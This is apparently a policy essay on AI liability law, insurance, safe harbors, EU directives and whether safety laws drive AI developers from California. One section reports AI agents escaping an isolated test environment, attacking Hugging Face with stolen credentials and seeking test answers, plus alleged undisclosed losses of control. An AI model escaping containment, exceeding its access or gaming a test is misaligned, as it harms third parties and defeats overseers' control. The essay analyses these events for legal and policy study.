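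The rule on financial losses could matter greatly after a cyberattack. When a gas leak near Los Angeles emptied a neighbourhood in 2015, local businesses lost customers but suffered no injury or property damage. California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that they could not recover those losses in negligence. Shops that had to close because an AI agent disabled their payment provider might likewise be unable to recover their lost income.

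In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, treating the app as a product where the claim alleged design defects. Nuisance law varies more. A California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for makers of lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected it for an opioid manufacturer in 2021.

Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman makes nearly all of these claims. It alleges negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state seeks damages and up to $10,000 for each violation.

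Some people who agree on little else think existing liability law is a better foundation than a special regime for AI. When several AI leaders backed a slowdown in development in September 2026, David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, answered that they should "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, argued in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that liability already deters companies from building dangerous products, because investors will not fund them. Unlike Sacks, she wanted more safety laws in addition to existing ones.

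Teachout's point about investors looks doubtful for AI. Anthropic warned of catastrophic incidents in the registration statement for its planned share sale. It was still amending the statement in November 2026, so the warning had evidently not stopped the plan.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the lawsuits of November 2026

Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Agents escaped, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to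 a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. OpenAI also allegedly admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing, after publicly disclosing only 27.

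If the state proves these claims, OpenAI will struggle to argue that nobody could have expected the attack. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This could help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it also suggests that the danger was well known.

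The state wants a court to order safer practices and make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation of the unfair-competition law, so the total depends on what counts as one violation. If the court counted 80 incidents, the penalty would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). If it counted a million misled customers, the penalty would be $5 billion. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, calculated mostly by counting each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh implants as a violation. As of early December, news reports showed no progress in the OpenAI case beyond the filing.

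Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the companies' own warnings and on incidents in which their agents acted without authorisation. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems as of 12 November, and from letting AI do research on more capable AI.

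Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but thinks the injunction will be considerably harder to win. One reason is that the supposedly unlawful practices listed in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) include both hacking other people's computers, which is already illegal, and developing artificial general intelligence, which no statute forbids. To challenge the latter, the plaintiffs will probably need the vaguer claims of unfairness and nuisance. California also requires private plaintiffs in such cases to have lost money or property, although its Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff to deal with the problem. By 13 November, no defendant had responded in court and no judge had ruled.

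Supporters of safety statutes can reply that both cases show companies also face uncertainty under existing law. OpenAI faces a penalty that could be trivial or enormous under a statute with no provisions on AI. Bot Mutiny also mentions a separate lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow development, so some companies are being sued both for continuing development and for allegedly agreeing to slow it.

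The reply is valid but incomplete. A new statute doesn't remove the older claims unless its text provides for that, and American courts usually treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of care, but not conclusive evidence. A developer might therefore take on the new duties and still face much of the old uncertainty.

### When the harm is larger than the developer

Suppose a developer with $300 million in assets causes $2 billion of harm. Even if the victims win everything they ask for, the company can pay at most 15 percent. Shareholders normally lose only what they invested, so the victims bear the other $1.7 billion.

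This weakens deterrence. Suppose the disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening and a $10 million precaution would prevent it. The expected harm is 1 percent of $2 billion, or $20 million, so Learned Hand's formula requires the precaution. But the developer can lose only its $300 million, so its expected loss is $3 million, which is less than the precaution would cost.

| Harm if the disaster happens | Expected harm at 1% | Developer's expected loss |
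|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $2 billion | $20 million | $3 million |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $3 million |

Liability stops adding to a developer's incentive to prevent harm once the harm exceeds the developer's assets. The biggest companies can pay far more than $300 million, but none could pay for a pandemic costing $1 trillion. This limit is the main weakness in the view that ordinary liability makes safety statutes unnecessary, and it affects liability under a safety statute just as much. Duties to test a model or fix a safeguard before release don't depend on what the developer could pay afterwards.

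In 2024, law professor Gabriel Weil proposed several changes to tort law to deal with this and related problems. One is strict liability for harm from the dangerous features of advanced AI. This would help victims when the evidence of carelessness lies inside a model that nobody fully understands. But it would not address the $300 million limit. Making careful developers pay for unavoidable accidents might also discourage useful models whose benefits go mostly to other people.

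Compulsory insurance deals with the limit more directly. If the developer had to carry $2 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $20 million without the precaution and close to zero with it, before the insurer's costs and profit. Spending $10 million on the precaution would save the developer money. But if the insurer can't tell whether the precaution is effective, it will charge every developer much the same, and the incentive disappears.

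Weil's most unusual proposal is to award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In the example, the developer escapes an expected $17 million in liability because it cannot pay the last $1.7 billion. Suppose the same carelessness has a 10 percent chance of causing a minor incident with $5 million of damage. Because 10 percent of $170 million is $17 million, a court could restore the missing incentive by adding $170 million to the damages for that incident, while the developer still had the money to pay.

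The arithmetic works, but American law would probably make such an award difficult. The Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional, and here they would be 34 times as large. California also generally requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud for punitive damages. A court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that had not happened. The Hugging Face break-in is the kind of near miss Weil's proposal is meant for, but California is seeking civil penalties and profits, not punitive damages.

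### What insurers cover and exclude

Compulsory insurance needs willing insurers, and in 2026 many were becoming less willing to cover AI-related losses. A standard business policy may cover such a loss because nobody thought to exclude it. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that in September most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, which left claims open to dispute. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found that by November AI exclusions were spreading through general-liability policies and errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes.

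Insurance exclusions don't necessarily make clear which AI claims a policy covers. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over the new wording. Suppose an employer uses a model to sort job applications, a manager makes the final choices, and a rejected applicant sues for discrimination. An exclusion for claims "arising out of" AI might apply to all of the lawsuit, part of it or none of it.

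Specialist insurers sell AI cover. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and newer firms cover losses from errors by chatbots and agents. Their advertised limits have typically been in the tens of millions of dollars. That is useful for a company whose chatbot gives bad advice, but far too little for a $2 billion disaster.

Most of these policies protect businesses that use AI, but developers have a similar problem. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, reported that Anthropic warned in its registration statement that its insurance might not give "sufficient coverage" for a catastrophic incident. The article's headline refers to the capacity of any single insurer, whereas the nonprofits suing Anthropic read the amended version as a warning about the entire insurance industry.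 The difference matters because several insurers can share a risk too large for one.

Anthropic's IPO filing also disclosed uncapped promises to compensate other parties and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance did not fully cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). A small developer could not have survived that settlement.

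Opponents of AI liability can point to insurers' caution as evidence that the risk is too uncertain to price. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants government to help build a stronger insurance market so that insurance speeds up the use of AI. Nuclear power is a possible model. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. In return, the law limits their total liability. The fund makes much more money available than one company's policy would, but victims bear any loss above the limit unless Congress provides more.

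### Liability safe harbors

A safe harbor, or conditional protection from some lawsuits, would reduce a developer's uncertainty. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private organizations to certify AI models. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The bill did not pass that year.

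The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, is narrower and is separate from New York's RAISE Act. It concerns professionals such as doctors and lawyers who use AI to serve their clients. A developer would be immune from certain civil claims if it published a model card describing the system's abilities and limits, along with the main instructions that shape its behaviour, and kept both up to date. The immunity would not cover recklessness, fraud or deliberate misconduct. The bill has not become law.

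In 2026 an Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected frontier developers from liability for critical harms if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. In July Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, as its frontier safety law.

The case for safe harbors is strongest where technical standards are good but juries are unpredictable. A developer that passed a demanding independent examination would know its legal position, and the examiner could update its methods faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Small companies might benefit most, since they can't afford years of litigation. The promise of protection could also persuade developers to accept inspections they would otherwise resist.

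The effect of liability protection depends heavily on what a developer must do to qualify. Under SB 3444, a company could publish its reports, carelessly leave out an inexpensive safeguard, and escape liability for a disaster as long as it was not reckless, which roughly means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it. The victims would lose their claim against the company even if it could easily have paid. Under private certification, if developers choose and pay their certifiers, a lenient certifier may attract more business. Credit-rating agencies had a similar reason to please the banks whose securities they rated before the 2008 financial crisis.

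The RISE Act's supporters can reply that a doctor is better placed than a software company to judge whether advice suits a patient. This is reasonable when the doctor can check the advice. It is less reasonable when a model misses a tumour that the doctor could not see either, because a model card will not show the error in that scan. The patient might then have no claim against either the developer or a careful doctor.

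A safe harbor is easier to defend if it creates only a presumption of reasonable care, which a victim can rebut with evidence that the developer hid a danger or ignored a cheap safeguard. This would give the developer less certainty than immunity, but more protection than SB 1047 would have given.

### The European Union's two directives

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people sue over AI harm that was someone's fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In certain cases, once a victim had proved a company's fault, the court would have presumed that the fault caused the AI's harmful output unless the company rebutted the presumption. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

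The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person who suffers injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that they are likely.

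The directive also gives clearer answers than American law in all three situations. A manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party's act contributes to the harm, so a company is still liable when a hacker exploits a defect in its product. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain responsible for the harm this behaviour causes.

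However, only individuals can claim compensation under it, and it does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, so a European company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law. Manufacturers can also defend themselves by showing that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, though member states can restrict that defence. That defence may become the most important argument in a case about a model with a hidden tendency that no existing test could detect.

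The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a model for free should therefore be exempt, and a company that builds the model into a product it sells is liable for the defects. The exemption is much less certain for a business such as Meta, partly because Llama's licence is restrictive. A court might also decide that a company that gives a model away to strengthen its other products is still acting commercially.

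## Whether researchers and companies would leave

Opponents of SB 1047 predicted that many developers would leave to avoid legal exposure, but their warnings mixed together four kinds of departure. Researchers might take jobs in other states or countries. A company might move its headquarters, train its models in data centres elsewhere, or stay where it is and withhold a product from people in the regulated place. These departures differ considerably in their costs and legal effects. A researcher who moves from San Francisco to Seattle takes her skills out of California but may still work for the same developer under the same law. A company that blocks Californians from using its chatbot may not relocate any employees.

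### What opponents predicted

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Senator Wiener on 21 August that SB 1047 would lead California's "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". It also endorsed a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". In the letter, OpenAI didn't estimate how many people would leave or say which duty would drive them out. Wiener complained that the letter failed to criticise "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

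OpenAI wanted Congress to make these rules instead. If Congress had imposed the same duties, engineers could not have avoided them by moving to another state, so OpenAI's prediction was mostly an objection to one state acting alone. Lofgren's point about incorporation was even weaker, since OpenAI and Anthropic were already Delaware corporations and SB 1047 did not depend on where a developer was incorporated.

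Trade groups were blunter. Chamber of Progress, in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, expected companies to flee, "taking their tax revenue with them", partly for fear of perjury charges. Newsom had this risk in mind when he vetoed the bill, noting in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 largest AI companies were in California (Brice 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). That number shows how much the state could lose, but also how strongly AI companies prefer California despite its high taxes and expensive housing.

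The prediction will come true only if the law burdens developers more than leaving would, leaving frees them from the law, and enough of them leave to matter.

### What companies did after warning the EU

Companies issued similar warnings about the EU's AI Act in 2023, and enough time has passed to see what they did next.

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, Sam Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI has since opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich. In July 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which describes how developers can meet the act's duties for general-purpose models. In June 2023, more than 150 executives from companies including Siemens, Renault and Heineken warned that the draft act could drive innovative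 companies abroad. Those three companies still have their headquarters in Europe. The AI developer Mistral, which also lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models, stayed in Paris and raised €1.7 billion in September 2025.

The companies were not necessarily bluffing. Altman had objected to a draft that might have classed ChatGPT as a high-risk system, and the final act put general-purpose models in a separate category with lighter duties. When a threat to leave helps change a law, it will usually look empty afterwards because the company no longer has a reason to carry it out.

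Some companies have, however, delayed or withheld products in the EU. Google launched its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024 and brought it to the EU more than two months later. In 2024 Meta refused to license its new image-reading Llama models to people and companies based in the EU, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation.

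Data-protection and competition law probably influenced these decisions more than the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. But the decisions show that companies unsure of the rules will delay or withhold products in a market of some 450 million people without moving their headquarters. If frontier safety laws drive anything out of a place, it will most likely be products.

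### A laboratory that moves to Austin and still sells to Californians

Wiener called the warning that companies would leave California a "tired argument", Brice reported in August 2024, because the bill would still apply to businesses that offered their services to Californians. By his reasoning, a laboratory that moved its headquarters and staff from San Francisco to Austin and trained its next model in Texas would still be covered if it sold its chatbot to Californians.

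The wording of the bill supports him. The bill defined a developer as a person that trains a model above its thresholds, without mentioning where the training happens or where the company has its offices. Any limit on the bill's reach would therefore have come mainly from the US Constitution.

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against other states' businesses or burden their trade too heavily, a rule known as the dormant commerce clause. In 2023 the Supreme Court applied this rule to a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in confined stalls. Nearly all the farms were in other states, and farmers alleged that the law would raise production costs by 9.2 percent. The court still upheld the law because it regulated sales in California.

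Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's memo for an industry group, applies the pork case to AI. It concludes that states are on "relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI that a company develops, deploys or sells within their borders, but are more open to legal challenge when they regulate development elsewhere. The industry group would presumably have preferred a stronger conclusion against state regulation, which makes the concession more credible.

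The laboratory in Austin would find it hard to avoid duties attached to release, because California could insist on safeguards for a chatbot that Californians use. The laboratory could more easily challenge SB 1047's requirement that developers have a safety plan and a way to shut the model down before training began, because it would train the model in Texas. California would answer that the model is for sale in California, and that a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen could kill people there. Arnold & Porter think significant effects inside a state may be enough to justify such rules, but courts have not yet said how significant they must be.

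Two recent decisions favour California. In one, *Flynt v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a state law that bars owners of licensed card rooms from investing in certain casinos elsewhere. It held that California was setting a condition for a licence to do business in the state rather than regulating casinos in Nevada. The comparison with AI is imperfect because neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 created a licence.

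The other decision involves a law more like SB 53. California requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $500 million in revenue to publish their climate-related financial risks. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed the claim that this law reached too far beyond California, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board*. SB 53 also consists largely of disclosure duties and has the same $500 million threshold. The companies separately challenged the climate law on free-speech grounds, and developers could try the same argument against SB 53.

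The practical effect of each move would be roughly as follows.

| What the developer does | Does it escape California's duties? |
|---|---|
| Moves its headquarters to Austin but still sells to Californians | Hardly any of them |
| Trains in Texas but keeps its staff in San Francisco | Hardly any of them |
| Keeps its staff in San Francisco but blocks Californian users | Not the duties on development |
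| Moves all its operations out and blocks Californian users | Probably most of them |

Wiener's reply is a good answer to the threat to move a headquarters, but not to the threat to withhold products. It even makes the second threat more plausible, because it shows that a company can escape the law only by giving up its Californian customers. In the pork case, the Supreme Court noted that farmers who disliked the law could withdraw from the California market. Californians would then go without the product.

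He also assumes that a company can choose its market. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot stop Californians from downloading them. Arnold & Porter suggest that a company with no practical way to keep its product out of a state would have a better constitutional argument than one that can block users by location.

Other states have since made such laws harder to avoid by relocating. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the New York law covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates "in whole or in part" in the state. It would therefore cover a laboratory in Austin with customers in Manhattan. To avoid the laws in California, New York and Illinois, the laboratory would have to stop doing business in states with about a fifth of the American population.

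### Whether complying costs more than leaving

California has about 12 percent of the US population. Suppose a developer has $5 billion a year in revenue from American customers, and 12 percent of it, or $600 million, comes from California. If complying with the state's safety law costs $20 million a year, blocking users there makes financial sense only if the developer's profit on Californian sales is less than $20 million, or about 3.3 percent of that revenue.

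The $20 million is an assumption, and probably a high one for SB 53. Large developers were already writing safety frameworks and testing their models before the law required it. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation during drafting, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A developer would have to pay the maximum penalty for 20 violations a year to reach $20 million.

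SB 1047 would have cost developers more because it required annual audits and set no fixed limit on damages. But leaving California would not have protected a developer from much of that liability, since injured Californians can often use ordinary negligence law to sue an out-of-state company that sells to them.

The cost of delay is harder to estimate. A developer that had to hold back a new model for three months while it improved its safeguards could lose far more than $20 million if a competitor released a similar model in the meantime. But moving to Austin would not remove the delay for Californian users. The developer could release the model everywhere else first and bring it to California three months later, much as OpenAI did with Sora in Europe. A temporary gap like this is a more realistic worry than a permanent withdrawal.

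### How far money moves scientists

Nobody has measured how frontier safety laws affect where AI researchers live. The best evidence on whether top scientists move for financial reasons comes from studies of taxes.

In *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, Moretti and Wilson (2017) followed "star scientists", the 5 percent of American inventors with the most patents over the previous ten years. Patent applications list inventors' home addresses, so they could see who had moved from one state to another between 1977 and 2010. They compared the number of moves between each pair of states with changes in the two states' taxes. This removes the influence of state characteristics that don't change, such as California's climate or its universities.

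"The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners" found that a 1 percent rise in after-tax income in one state relative to another increased the net flow of star scientists towards it by about 1.8 percent in the long run. The number of star scientists living in the state rose by less, about 0.4 percent a year, because the flow is small compared with that number. When New York cut its top income tax rate from 7.5 to 6.85 percent in 2006, the paper's estimates imply that the state gained about three star scientists a year. After ten years that would be 30 people, or 2.6 percent of the state's star scientists.

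Suppose a safety law costs a California AI developer $20 million a year, and the developer employs 1,000 researchers whose pay totals $1 billion. If it recovered the entire cost by cutting their pay, they would earn 2 percent less. If jobs in another state still paid the old amount, and the researchers responded as star scientists did to taxes, about eight of the 1,000 would leave California each year. This example exaggerates the effect, because a company competing for scarce researchers would be unlikely to cut their pay, and a rival in another state would face the same law if it sold to Californians.

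Moretti and Wilson found that higher corporate taxes usually drove scientists away by reducing companies' demand for them. But in states that tax a company according to how much it sells there, regardless of how many people it employs there, corporate tax had no effect on where scientists moved. A company gains nothing by moving its laboratory if its tax depends on where its customers are, and the same reasoning applies to a safety law that covers companies based on where their customers are. This is some of the best evidence for Wiener's side, though it concerns taxes rather than legal duties.

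Smaller shifts within companies are still possible. Where payroll affected the tax bill, firms with laboratories in several states moved research between them. When companies could keep 10 percent more of their profits in a state after corporate tax, the average firm's share of star scientists there rose by 0.7 percentage points. Google or Meta could similarly expand an office outside California without announcing a move.

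Moves between countries look different. In *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2015) focused on "superstars", the top 1 percent of inventors by the number and influence of their patents, in eight rich countries from 1977 to 2000. To isolate the effect of taxes, they compared superstars with slightly less successful inventors, who were less likely to pay the top rate. When after-tax income fell by 10 percent, the number of superstars working in their home country fell by only about 0.3 percent, while the number of foreign superstars fell by about 10 percent.

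In a country with 500 domestic and 500 foreign superstars, that would mean losing one or two domestic superstars and about 50 foreign ones. Frontier laboratories employ many people from abroad, so a national law that made American research less attractive could drive away more researchers than the domestic figure suggests. But Akcigit and colleagues found that inventors were less sensitive to a country's taxes when their employer did much of its research there, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in the United States.

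Evidence from taxes is an imperfect guide to the effects of safety laws. A tax takes money from the scientist herself, whereas SB 53 requires some paperwork from her employer and gives her some legal protection if she reports a danger. Scientists may also care about things other than pay. Moretti and Wilson found that personal taxes did not affect whether academic scientists moved, and suggested that colleagues and prestige mattered more to them. A safety law that stopped researchers from doing the work they cared about might make them leave when a tax would not.

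### Stem cells, privacy and recombinant DNA

American stem-cell research gives some support to that worry. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to existing cell lines. Roger Pedersen, a leading researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, had already decided to leave for Cambridge in England, citing the political uncertainty around his work. So the prospect of a restriction can be enough to make a researcher leave.

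Aaron Levine, then at Princeton, surveyed stem-cell scientists and other biomedical scientists across the country to test whether Pedersen was typical. The stem-cell scientists were significantly more likely to have received a job offer in the previous 12 months, according to California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* reports that many of the extra offers came from abroad. But scientists who receive offers don't necessarily move, and a young field with plenty of new money might attract more offers even without restrictions at home.

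Levine later compared states, some of which had restricted stem-cell research while others funded it. In *State stem cell policy and the geographic preferences of scientists*, he found that permissive policies strongly predicted where stem-cell scientists wanted to work, at least in the field's early years. The most prominent example was California, where voters had approved $3 billion for the research in 2004.

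Opponents of AI safety laws can fairly conclude from this that researchers respond to policy. But the stem-cell scientists could escape the restriction completely by moving, because a laboratory in England did not depend on American federal grants. The restriction also limited the research itself, whereas SB 53 doesn't forbid any kind of AI research. Even SB 1047 would have let researchers train and test a dangerous model, provided that the company had taken precautions and didn't release it.

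The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is closer to AI safety law in its reach. It covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, so a start-up that moves to Texas must still comply if it keeps its European customers. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied what happened to venture capital (money invested in young companies) after the regulation took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* compares deals in European technology companies with deals in the United States and the rest of the world. According to INFORMS, which published the study, the data run from more than two years before the EU adopted the regulation to almost a year after it took effect.

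European companies did worse on both measures. The number of monthly deals fell by 26.1 percent and the average amount raised per deal by 33.8 percent, according to a summary by the research group DCI. If both declines applied to the same set of deals, the total money raised would have fallen by about half. The declines were largest for new companies and those that relied on data. These are short-run effects, and some investors may have waited to see how regulators would behave. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up covering 2014 to 2019, found that American investors did fewer deals in the EU, especially with newer ventures. They partly offset the decline by investing jointly with European partners.

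This is strong evidence that a law can push business elsewhere even when it applies based on where a company's customers are. Investors moved their money even though companies could not escape the GDPR by relocating. This is probably because a young European company has most of its customers in Europe, so the GDPR affects most of its business, while a young American company has few European customers and can ignore them for a while.

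By contrast, a frontier developer in San Francisco and one in Austin sell to the same national and international market, so about the same share of their customers is in California and both face its law. The GDPR also applied to small companies from the beginning, whereas SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for large developers. A start-up should be able to afford a compliance department by the time it grows past the threshold, even if the prospect might still worry an investor.

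Supporters of regulation like best the example of biotechnology in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and the city council responded by halting the riskier experiments. A board of local residents studied the matter for months. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that let most of the work go ahead under federal safety guidelines with some local additions, but banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment.

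Some scientists did leave. Tom Maniatis, a molecular biologist at Harvard, moved to Caltech partly because of the controversy and returned a few years later. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard went to a British military laboratory to try to clone the human insulin gene, because it could not get the required containment at home. But Biogen, a company Gilbert had cofounded, opened a laboratory in Cambridge in 1982, and the city became one of the world's largest biotechnology centres.

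The ordinance was easier to escape than SB 53 in one respect, because it governed only work done inside the city. A company could have avoided it by opening across the river in Boston, but the companies came to Cambridge anyway, mainly because Harvard and MIT were there. Cambridge also had detailed federal guidelines, which AI laws lack, specifying what a laboratory should do for each class of experiment. The region south of San Francisco, where Genentech opened in the 1970s, became a biotechnology centre without an ordinance like Cambridge's. As a single case, Cambridge shows at most that a local safety law need not prevent an industry from growing.

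### California since SB 53

Nearly a year after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, and the main American developers still sell their newest models to Californians. In 2024 OpenAI had predicted an exodus, but in October 2025, a month after Newsom signed SB 53, it promised California's attorney general that it would stay in the state. The promise was part of a settlement over OpenAI's plan to restructure its business, so it is weaker evidence of the company's free choice than it might seem. Still, if OpenAI had expected SB 53 to drive away its engineers, it would have had a strong reason not to make that promise.

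A company's state of incorporation is almost no evidence of whether safety laws drive companies away, because so many technology companies register in Delaware wherever they work. The location of training is also almost no evidence. By the time SB 53 took effect, developers had built or planned their largest data centres in places such as Abilene in Texas, Memphis in Tennessee and New Carlisle in Indiana. They wanted land and cheap electricity quickly, and these projects began before California had a frontier safety law.

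Hiring is the most useful measure and the hardest to interpret. In 2024 California had 15.7 percent of American job advertisements asking for AI skills, compared with 8.8 percent in Texas and 5.8 percent in New York, according to Stanford's AI Index. A fall in California's share during 2026 would be consistent with the objection. But most of these advertisements come from banks, hospitals and other employers that SB 53 doesn't cover, so the share could change a great deal even if hiring at frontier laboratories did not. A better test would follow individual researchers at the covered companies before and after the law, and compare them with researchers at smaller AI companies in the same city.

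Even that comparison would have to account for several other causes of departures. A proposed ballot measure would tax the wealth of billionaires who were resident in California on 1 January 2026, the day SB 53 took effect. Several rich investors and founders reportedly moved or cut their ties with the state in the weeks before. A careless researcher could easily misattribute their departures to AI regulation.

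In September 2025, ten days before Newsom signed SB 53, President Trump announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which many AI companies use to hire researchers from abroad. Akcigit and colleagues found much larger responses among foreign inventors than domestic ones, so a fee of this size might easily hide any effect of SB 53. People were also changing jobs for higher pay. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Someone who accepted would probably have stayed in California, since OpenAI is in San Francisco and Meta is about 30 miles away in Menlo Park.

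In the best-known departure during the debate over SB 1047, Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas. He cited an unrelated state law on what schools may tell parents about a child's gender identity. The following month he supported SB 1047, a decision he called a "tough call", Brice reported.

There is no sign yet of an exodus, but that is limited evidence against the objection. Moretti and Wilson found that the effect of a tax change was smaller in the first year and grew as people and firms had time to relocate. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, is also much milder than SB 1047, the bill OpenAI opposed, so developers staying under SB 53 wouldn't show that they would have stayed under SB 1047.

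### Researchers who wanted stricter rules

The objection assumes that researchers want to avoid regulation. Many do, and some of the best-known academics in the field opposed SB 1047. But in September 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign the bill. They thought it reasonable to require the most powerful AI companies to test whether their models could cause severe harm. They wrote in a personal capacity, mostly against their employers' position.

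Two former OpenAI researchers had already criticised the company's opposition in August, as reported in DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024). They had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI safely.

The signatories were a small share of those companies' employees, and they chose to sign, so the letter can't show what the typical researcher thought. OpenAI's prediction was not based on a survey either. The letter does show that a safety law could attract some researchers as well as repel others, and that OpenAI could not speak for all its engineers when it warned that they would leave.

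Some researchers have left AI laboratories because they thought safety was getting too little attention. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly over disagreements about safety. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, complaining publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic two weeks later. None of these moves required leaving San Francisco. The easiest moves to document are between employers in the same city, and a state law that binds those employers equally can't cause or prevent many of these moves.

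OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff, which became public on 1 October 2026, is harder to interpret. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

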